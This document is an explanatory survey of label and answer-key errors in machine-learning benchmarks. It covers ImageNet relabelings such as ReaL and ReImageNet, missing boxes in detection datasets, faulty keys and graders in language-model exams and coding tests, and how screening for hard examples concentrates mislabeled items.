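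The flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have an error, but there were far fewer of them. The algorithm had left 89% of the validation set unflagged, and 16% of that is about 14% of the whole. Adding the 6% from the flagged images gives an estimated error rate of about 20%. By this estimate, the algorithm and the workers had found less than a third of the errors.

The 20% figure includes multi-label images, which account for 9.1 of the 16 percentage points. Without them, experts rejected the labels of 6.9% of the unflagged images, or about 6.1% of the validation set. Adding the flagged images whose labels the workers clearly rejected, another 3.4% of the validation set, brings the total to just under 10%.

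### Relabeling ImageNet

Some projects relabeled only part of the validation set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes one that covered 40% of the images, and Tsipras and colleagues covered 20%, or ten images per class. Because workers can't keep a thousand classes in mind, Tsipras and colleagues first narrowed each image to a few candidate labels, then asked workers to pick one for each distinct object.

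Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, extended the work to the whole set and called the result ReaL, for Reassessed Labels. They started with 19 image models that proposed classes for each picture. Five computer vision experts labeled 256 images, and the team used these labels to pick six models whose proposals contained 97.1% of the correct labels, with about seven proposals per image. If all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review. Five raters reviewed each of the other 24,889 images and marked every proposed class "yes", "no" or "maybe". The team then combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote because it drew indirectly on expert websites.

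The raters' answers left 3,163 images (6.3%) with no accepted class. On the other 46,837, the original label was among the accepted classes 90.02% of the time, so about 10% of those labels are wrong. Guo also counts the images with no accepted class as errors and arrives at 15.7%.

ReaL could have missed errors in the half of the images that no rater saw. Its six models had learned ImageNet's classes from the training labels, which workers produced with the same yes-or-no procedure as the validation labels, so the models could repeat a mistake common to both sets. Beyer and colleagues also tried to clean the training set using a model alone. They trained it on nine tenths of the images at a time and compared its predictions for the remaining tenth with the labels. The model agreed with about 90% of the labels. Nobody checked the other 10% by hand, so it is unclear how many of them are wrong.

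Volkov and colleagues made a new annotation from scratch in 2026 and named it ReImageNet. They recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs. Each annotator labeled groups of related classes (a median of seven per group), so that easily confused classes came up together. Before labeling, the annotator studied the images in each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table, whereas the 2009 procedure began with the class name.

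For each image, the annotators drew a box around every prominent object and named it. Their software suggested up to five boxes and showed the 20 classes that an image-and-text model rated most likely, with sample pictures of each. For animal species, they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. The team also gave the same images to several annotators without telling them, and anyone who fell below the expected standard had to recheck their work.

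On 4,150 images, the recorded label matches none of the objects that the annotators marked, and another 1,886 images (3.8%) show nothing from the thousand classes. Volkov and colleagues count both groups as incorrect labels, 12% of the total. A third of the images (33.3%) show more than one class, over twice the rate in ReaL (14.9%), partly because of the early rule to label every visible object.

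### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate for ImageNet's validation set | Images that people examined | Counts incomplete labels as errors? | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, workers only | 5,440 flagged | yes | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, with the expert sample | 5,440 flagged, plus 1,000 unflagged | yes | about 20% |
| The same, with incomplete labels and split votes left out | the same | no | just under 10% |
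| ReaL, as Guo counts it | 24,889 | no | 15.7% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | no | 12% |

About half of the 20% figure comes from the rule about incomplete labels, and the 5.8% figure is so low because unflagged images were not reviewed. Once the estimates use the same rule, the range narrows to roughly 10–16%.

The remaining spread reflects real differences between relabelers. In Guo's comparison, ReImageNet agreed with ReaL, an earlier relabeling, on 86% of images. Much of this agreement is expected, because most of the original labels are right under both. Without the unsure images, which Guo leaves out, ReImageNet's error rate is 11.1%, and ReaL's is 15.7%. Two relabelings that picked errors at random at those rates would still agree on about 77% of images. The same figures imply that the original label is wrong under both relabelings on only about 6% of images, and under at least one of them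 on about 20%. The table's 5.8% and 20% come from a different procedure, so the match is a coincidence, but the range from 6% to 20% shows how much the estimate can change with the choice of judges alone.

Guo also compared two relabelings, ReaL and ReImageNet, on 292 random images. ReImageNet rejects only 36% of the labels that ReaL rejects, and ReaL catches 56% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects. Guo then gave the same images to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. ReImageNet also rejects 68% of the labels that both models rejected, and the models caught 47% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects. Measured against ReImageNet, the models therefore raised fewer false alarms than ReaL but missed about half of the errors. ReImageNet rejects only about 32 of the 292 labels, so all four percentages are rough. Its annotators also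 worked with suggestions from a model, which may have made their labels more like an AI model's.

### Missing and misplaced boxes

In object detection, the bounding boxes can be wrong as well as the class labels. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday scenes, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes for research on self-driving cars. They split the work into small tasks. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds, each adding objects the previous rounds had missed. Other annotators then drew a tight box around the object at each point, and finally annotators voted on its class.

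| Benchmark | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |

The percentages are relative to the number of original boxes, and they depend heavily on which objects are counted. This is clearest for KITTI, whose makers had marked some regions as "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues labeled the objects in those regions anyway. When they left out small and disputed objects, KITTI's missing boxes fell from 57.4% to 2.4%. With the same restriction, COCO had more misplaced boxes (9.5%) than missing ones (7.3%).

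A misplaced box surrounds a real object but fits it badly. The object's edge can be uncertain, for instance when a parked car hides half of a bicycle, and two careful people might then draw different boxes. Penquitt and colleagues collected many votes on each object's class but did not measure how much independent annotators would differ on its outline. Some of the boxes they count as misplaced may therefore lie within the normal range of human disagreement.

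Algorithms do worse at finding errors in object detection datasets than they did on ImageNet. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published error finders that had done well on artificial errors. On real errors, all three did worse than a simple baseline that ranked a detection model's finds by confidence, counting only those with no matching labeled box. On COCO, at its best setting, the baseline found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its suggestions were real errors. Reviewing every unmatched detection would have found 98% of the errors, but only about one suggestion in 50 would have been an error.

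### Errors in the corrections

Relabelers also have gaps in their knowledge. ReImageNet's annotators come from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and Volkov and colleagues note that they had to learn about some classes from material online, such as the abaya, a robe worn by many Muslim women. The annotators were not wildlife experts, although dogs, birds, snakes and insects make up a large part of ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for such fine distinctions, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. The shared table of definitions kept the annotators consistent, but a wrong definition would cause the same mistake across a whole class.

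The raters' lack of expert knowledge also limited ReaL. Beyer and colleagues showed raters cases in which a model's answer differed from the accepted labels and asked whether the model was really wrong. ReaL had removed more than half of the mistakes in the original labels. On fine-grained classes, however, the raters often could not decide, and ReaL's labels were about as good as the original ones.

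Suggested labels can also influence annotators, though Penquitt and colleagues found that the effect varied between datasets. Proposing a class raised its share of the votes by an average of 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and 7.0 points for Pascal VOC, but did not raise it for KITTI. The researchers' statistical correction reduced the effect for kitchen objects to 7.2 points. ReImageNet's annotators could not see the name of the model that made the suggestions, which keeps them from deferring to a famous model but not from deferring to suggestions in general.

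Checkers can be wrong even when they all agree. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "tick", and confident learning proposed "scorpion". The workers accepted the change, but the animal is a camel spider. The form named only those two classes, and the scorpion at least looked similar. When workers and experts reviewed the same sample of flagged images, the workers replaced the recorded label with the model's class on 24.7% of them and the experts on 17.7%. The experts rejected both classes more often, at 10.6% against 6.4%.

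Volkov and colleagues had expected that good guidelines and trained annotators would be enough to finish the labeling in one pass. They then reviewed a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed with their annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own. In the other half, they kept their labels and the model was wrong. The team has since begun a second pass, using final guidelines and suggestions from stronger models.

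## Wrong answer keys in tests of language models

Tests of language models also have label noise. Here the label is an entry in an answer key or an automatic check that passes or fails each answer. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, lists three causes of bad questions: wrong keys, ambiguous wording and grading mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has a wrong answer key for a physics problem about the apparent angles between four stars. The key gives −√2, but the answer is a ratio of two nonnegative quantities. The solution's algebra is correct, but its final arithmetic is wrong and should give 2 − √2.

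Other questions are defective, so no key could be right. A question in one physics benchmark lists three possible times for an electron to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed. A grader can also reject a correct answer because of its form, as in Truong's example of a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the key has "4".

The label-noise bracket from the first section extends easily to cover the grader:

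P(marked right) − P(right) = P(wrong but accepted) − P(right but rejected)

Defective questions have to come out before this sum makes sense, because no answer to them is right.

### Error rates in three well-known exams

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual review of 5,700 MMLU questions, covering all 57 subjects. More than 9% of them had errors, and the estimated error rate for the whole exam is 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in about 57% of its questions. The answer key was wrong for 33% of the virology questions, 14% were unclear, and 4% had several correct answers.

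Harder exams had more errors, partly because their makers kept the questions that models got wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used a literature-searching agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

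Published papers sometimes contradict each other, so a conflicting paper doesn't prove an answer wrong, and the 30% estimate may be too high. The exam's makers ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both people and its AI tools had validated.

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, but on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the group had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only twelve of the problems are public, so outsiders had little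 chance of finding the errors.

### Which cause costs the most points

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' own graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then examined each rejection to determine whether the error came from the benchmark (a bad question or a wrong key), the grader or the model.

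| Benchmark | How it grades | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault | Score before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | a language model compares answers | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | fixed rules compare formulas | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | fixed rules compare formulas | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
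| UGPhysics | fixed rules, then a language model | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections resulted from model errors. Nearly all the grader errors come from the two benchmarks that grade by fixed rules alone. In one PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but PHYBench's rule compares how formulas are written, so the model scored zero.

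The reviewers' verdicts are fairly reliable on the most important question, whether the model was at fault. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and chose the same cause for 71% of them. In most of the other cases, they disagreed only about whether the cause was the benchmark or the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault on 22 questions (11%). However, the reviewers saw an AI's preliminary review before deciding, and the work on object detection showed that such suggestions can sway people.

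The higher scores need careful interpretation because Ansari and colleagues looked for faults only among the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Dropping the faulty ones from these four benchmarks was therefore bound to raise its score. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model earned the equivalent of about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the correction and 91 out of 116 after it. Removing 86 questions accounts for almost all of the rise from 47.3% to 78.7%. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had solved many of the dropped questions and the keys were wrong.

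CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of solids and liquids, provides a fairer test because experts checked every question, not only those the model had failed. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes. A typical repair adds a missing convention. For example, one question in another benchmark, CritPt, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard definitions of spin to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

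Scores on CritPt can depend heavily on the grading procedure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt's 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues regraded 56 of them before repairing any question, using answers their own experts had derived because the official ones are secret. The model scored 82.6% on those 56. Even if it had failed the other 14, its overall score would have been 66%, about twice the reported figure. Outsiders cannot compare the two sets of answers, so it is unclear whether the official key or the official grader caused the gap.

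### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks grade answers with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, long the most widely reported of these benchmarks, gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and asks it to fix the code. The model never sees the tests, and it passes only if its fix satisfies all of them. OpenAI produced the benchmark in 2024 by cleaning up an earlier set. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

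OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole set is seriously faulty.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the reviewed problems, was tests that require one particular way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a program that fixes the bug without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

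OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken, and engineers working separately judged 249 broken. The Decoder describes one task that asked for a single space when the hidden test expected two. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

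Engineers said that 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The review of SWE-bench Verified would mostly have missed this fault, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

### Agreement among models as an error detector

Having experts check every question is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to select which ones to check. If many strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. This method resembles confident learning, but it uses several already trained models instead of one trained on the dataset.

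Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder checked MMLU's answer keys in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance reached a verdict on 63 of these and found the key wrong in every case. The models' shared answer was right on 61. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other.

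One of the 69 questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook result, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

How well the method works depends on how strict the rule is. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Most of these questions had correct keys and were hard. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

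Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a looser rule on four medical benchmarks with 3,076 questions. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of 612 questions. It received the question and the key but not the models' answers, and it had to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each complaint. The two rejected the key or the question itself in 59 of the 94 cases.

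| Questions | Rule for suspecting the key | Suspected | Found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | all 12 models give the same answer and the key has another | 69 | 63, with 6 unresolved |
| MMLU-Pro | at least 36 of 37 models do so | 7 | 6 |
| Four medical benchmarks | all 12 models miss, and at least 8 agree | 94 | 59, according to the AI reviewers |

The strict rules raise few false alarms, but they miss many wrong keys. Human reviewers had already corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of these, so the method would have missed 51, or 60%. Adding the 29 errors that Yue and Vance found themselves gives at least 114 wrong keys among the 5,406 questions, of which unanimous disagreement revealed 63.

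Models can also agree because they share a mistake. They learn from much of the same text, so twelve models don't give twelve independent judgments. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports on three models that graded about 1,000 short answers as pass or fail. Each model was wrong on 15 to 17% of them. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about four answers, but they were wrong together on 89. Some of those answers were probably hard for anyone to grade, but the models' agreement on them would be just as misleading.

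A person therefore has to make the final decision about whether a key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied the method this way to statistics exams, checking the original exam materials whenever at most one model had matched the key. Two keys were wrong. The other suspicious questions were hard, relied on an image or referred to a different question. No clinician checked the AI reviewers' verdicts in the medical audit, but Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can.

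The method's main weakness is that it misses wrong keys when models give the same wrong answer. This can happen if the person who wrote the key had a common misconception, or if the models saw the key during training. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found models giving the keyed answer to faulty questions, which may be a sign of memorising. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned when the real project had added it. In such cases a model scores a point because of the benchmark's mistake, as image models do when they reproduce wrong ImageNet labels.

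Few audits check how often the keys to easy questions are wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal had their AI reviewers check 60 of the 1,448 questions on which all twelve models matched the key, and the reviewers rejected none. With a sample that small, up to about 5% of the 1,448 keys, or some 70, could still be faulty, and an AI reviewer may share the models' misconceptions. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, took a better approach with their 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. They gave experts a mix of 40 questions that models had found easiest or hardest, without telling them which were which. The experts flagged 21 for revision or removal.

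### Effects on rankings

Correcting an answer key can change the ranking of models, but sometimes it has little effect. Removing the 125 medical questions that the AI reviewers rejected raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one model moved ahead of another it had been tied with. All twelve models had missed 65 of the removed questions, so those questions lowered every score equally. Only the other 60 could have affected the ranking.

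Grading errors are more likely than wrong answer keys to change how models rank, because they depend on how each model writes its answers. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was last of three models under the original grader, at 26.5%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (39.5%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5%). With corrected grading it was first, at 90.2%, but the other two were within three points of it. The original gaps of 13 and 20 points therefore came mostly from grading errors. The order of the three models also changed on UGPhysics but stayed the same on the other four benchmarks.

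Stanford AI Lab reports a larger jump in ranking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which 88, or about 5%, were faulty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. When most models answer nearly every question correctly, a few dozen faulty questions can determine their ranking.

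## Why hard and derived test sets hold more errors

A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once they answer nearly every example correctly. Builders of new benchmarks often respond by using a failure screen, in which they run one or more models on a pool of examples and keep only the ones the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam and several successors to ImageNet used such screens. These screens are meant to collect hard examples, such as an animal half hidden in grass, but they also keep mislabeled ones. If a photo of a sidewinder is labeled "Saharan horned viper", a model that correctly answers "sidewinder" counts as wrong.

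### How a screen concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a pool has N examples, and W of them are mislabeled. S examples survive the screen, and M of those are mislabeled. The error share among the survivors is

M/S = (W/N) × (M/W) ÷ (S/N),

which is the error share overall, times the share of wrong labels that survive, divided by the share of all examples that survive. The screen raises the error share whenever mislabeled examples survive more often than the average example.

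Guo used the ReImageNet relabeling to identify wrong labels in ImageNet's validation images and found that 11.1% were wrong. The strictest screen kept only the 3.8% of images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, and 61% of those had a wrong label. The screen therefore kept 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%, of the mislabeled images and 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%, of the correctly labeled ones. A mislabeled image was about 12 times as likely to be kept as a correctly labeled one.

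The other 79% of the wrong labels were excluded because at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label. All 66 classifiers were trained on ImageNet's training labels, which contain similar mistakes.

### What survives

The full experiment used 103 public classifiers: 67 trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 image-and-text models that match pictures to class names without such training, and 14 pretrained on up to billions of other images. Guo made the screens stricter by requiring more classifiers to fail, requiring each one to fail on several random crops of an image, or both. Guo also repeated the analysis using ReaL, the 2020 relabeling, as the ground truth.

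Even a mild screen for hard images greatly raises the share of wrong labels. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, gets about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label. This share is higher for more accurate models. It is 18% for AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A test set screened with a better model therefore starts with a higher share of label errors.

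Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, 26% have a correct label but show several objects from ImageNet's classes. Only 11% are correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which is what a test set's builder hopes to find.

These shares depend on the relabeling, which is least certain on such images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReImageNet's annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer about half the time in a review of images whose new label contradicted the original. A new label can be wrong without the original being right, so the 61% is not necessarily too high. The figure is 69% when ReaL's labels are taken as the truth.

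Some of the images that most models get wrong are correctly labeled. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared eleven very different models and found that nearly all of them missed the same 11.5% of the validation images. They considered wrong labels a minor cause, but they identified those labels with confident learning software, which misses many of ImageNet's errors. In Guo's experiment, a screen kept a similar share of the images (10.8%), and 41% of those had wrong labels. At that strictness, most of the images that models miss are still correctly labeled.

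Filtering a language test for hard examples also collects disputed ones. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models to remove the easy examples from four benchmarks. Annotators had agreed less often on the examples that remained. On one test of natural language inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third right. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model, because scores were near chance and small differences decided the order.

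Guo found the same effect in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. Official answers are disputed for 19% of all questions and for 66% of the questions that all six tested models failed. For one of those failed questions, "What is this man doing?", the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Others wrote "science", "watching" and "fixing something".

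### A curve that predicts the error share

Across 462 of Guo's screens, the error share depended mainly on how many images survived, and much less on how the screen was made stricter. The fitted curve is approximately

error share among survivors = 1.3 × error share overall × (share that survives)^(−0.47).

Each time the number of surviving images halves, the error share rises by a factor of about 1.39. For the single ResNet-50, 23.5% of the images survive, so the curve predicts an error share of 1.3 × 11.1% × 1.98, or 28.6%. The measured share was 27.6%. The curve is less accurate for the all-66 screen, where it predicts 68% and the measured share was 61%, but its average miss is only 1.4 percentage points. Guo also fitted a separate curve to each way of tightening a screen and used these curves to predict error shares for screens outside the fit. For the two other families of classifiers,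 the average miss was 2.4 points.

Guo then applied the rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images. One of them, ImageNet-D, consists of computer-generated pictures that four models got wrong. Guo also ran new screens on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by imitating ImageNet's procedure.

| Screen | Predicted error share | Measured error share |
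|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 zoomed crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: ResNet-50 fails, choosing among 200 classes | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: one ResNet-50 fails | 27% | 27% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 classifiers fail | 46% | 67% |

*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) provides the ground-truth labels for ImageNet-V2. Fourteen annotators reviewed classes proposed by a model, with two annotators per image, and five experienced annotators then resolved the disagreements on 6,425 images.

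The curve also predicted too few errors for the strictest screens on CIFAR-10. Only 0.8% of that benchmark's labels contradict the most common human vote, but the strictest screens by its most accurate classifiers left 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabeled. Guo's explanation, which fits the relation above, is that CIFAR-10 classifiers fail on about the same share of mislabeled images as ImageNet classifiers do but on far fewer correctly labeled ones, so mislabeled images make up more of what remains. Because the curve describes ImageNet's mix of hard and mislabeled images, builders who start from another pool would have to check by hand a sample of the images left after screening.

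### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

Two published benchmarks show how much the error rate depends on what builders do after the screen. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *ImageNet-Hard* from ImageNet and several of its derivatives. They kept only images that CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions, which left 13,925. They removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black picture labeled "great white shark". One team member flagged 3,133 of the rest as doubtful, and groups of students voted on whether to accept those labels, which removed another 2,280 images. Dropping some overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", brought the benchmark to 10,980 images. The team estimated from a manual inspection that 14.7% of the labels were still noisy.

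Guo's estimate is much higher. Guo matched 5,646 of the images to their ImageNet originals, and ImageNet-Hard accepts no correct answer for 32% of those with a clear verdict. A volunteer judged 200 images sampled from the other sources without seeing any model's answer, and 41% of the 143 labels that the volunteer could decide on were wrong. The cleaning probably missed so many errors because only one person looked at the roughly 10,500 unflagged images, and one person is unlikely to recognise mistakes across a thousand classes, many of them animal species.

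Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart and downloaded new pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They deleted every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either network gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear pictures showing only one of them. For dragonflies, the 81,413 downloaded pictures fell to 8,925 after the network screen, 1,452 after the limit on repeated misclassifications, and 80 after the students' selection.

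The volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could judge (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, although it is above the 6.5% that Guo measured in ImageNet for the same 200 classes. The sample is small, and the volunteer marked 60 of the 200 images unclear. Counting all 60 as correct would lower the share to 7%, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to 37%.

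ImageNet-A has few label errors for such a strict screen, partly because the networks could choose among only 200 classes and so could not confuse a picture with any of the other 800. In Guo's replay, this restriction cut the survivors from 6.9% of the images to 2.3%, but it removed correct and wrong labels about equally, so the error share hardly changed (28% and 24%). The curve predicted 60% errors because, on the curve, fewer survivors means a stricter screen.

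But 24% is nearly four times the 6.5% that the replay started from, so the screen itself concentrated errors. The students' selection probably removed most of them, and iNaturalist's species labels may have been better to begin with. AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models, also suggests that human checks remove errors. Other people confirmed that each question was answerable, and only 10.5% of the questions have a disputed answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2.

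### Errors in benchmarks derived from ImageNet

A derived benchmark can inherit errors even if its builders never chose examples that models get wrong. Some derived benchmarks reuse ImageNet's pictures and labels, as ImageNet-C does with artificially blurred or noisy copies. Others use new pictures but keep ImageNet's list of classes, some of which overlap or have misleading names.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six derived benchmarks without relabeling them. They ran GPT-5.4 and the image-and-text model SigLIP2-g on every image and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. They used ImageNet's corrected labels to measure how often such a shared answer is wrong, then measured how often the shared answer contradicts the recorded label on each derived benchmark. If the models share mistakes equally often on ImageNet and the derived benchmark, any excess of the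 second rate over the first must come from wrong labels. Multiplying that excess by the number of shared answers on the derived benchmark gives a minimum count of its errors.

| Benchmark | Images | Same answer from both models | Shared answer contradicts label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Minimum wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 (4.4%) |
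| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual poses) | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 (2.3%) |
| CounterAnimal (animals) | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 (2.2%) |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived sets have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate. They calculate these ratios relative to how often the two models share a wrong answer on ImageNet (2% to 5%), not relative to ImageNet's share of wrong labels (about 12%). The ratio for ImageNet-V2 is 2.4, but human relabeling finds that 11.9% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

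This also reconciles the two studies of ImageNet-A, which has the highest ratio in the table. Its labels differ from the models' shared answers 5.8 times as often as the models share mistakes on ImageNet, but its error rate could still be no higher than ImageNet's. Guo's 10% is also above the minimum of 5.8%, which matches the ratio of 5.8 only by coincidence.

The minimum is not guaranteed, however, because it assumes that the models share mistakes equally often. That assumption is weakest for ImageNet-A, whose builders chose pictures that fool classifiers, so some of the excess may be the models' own errors. The count also leaves out the 3,959 images on which the models disagree, and those may have more wrong labels. Guo had two other AI models check ImageNet-A, and they flagged only 4.0% of a sample as mislabeled. They flagged one of the 14 labels that the volunteer rejected.

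### What corrections changed in ImageNet-Hard

Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. The lenient way accepts either the original label or any class that ReImageNet found in the picture, and it raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict way accepts only classes actually in the picture and drops pictures that contain none. On the remaining 4,767 images, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain that could be chance. Under strict scoring, 26% of its former errors became correct, but 13% of its formerly correct answers became errors because they named objects that weren't in the picture.

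The order of the models changed little. Under strict scoring, Guo found a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where 1 means two rankings are identical, so only three or four in every hundred pairs of models swapped order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. CLIP, whose failures had defined the benchmark, ranked last of 103 models before the correction. It rose to 98th when Guo applied lenient corrections to the whole benchmark, using AI judges for the images from outside ImageNet.

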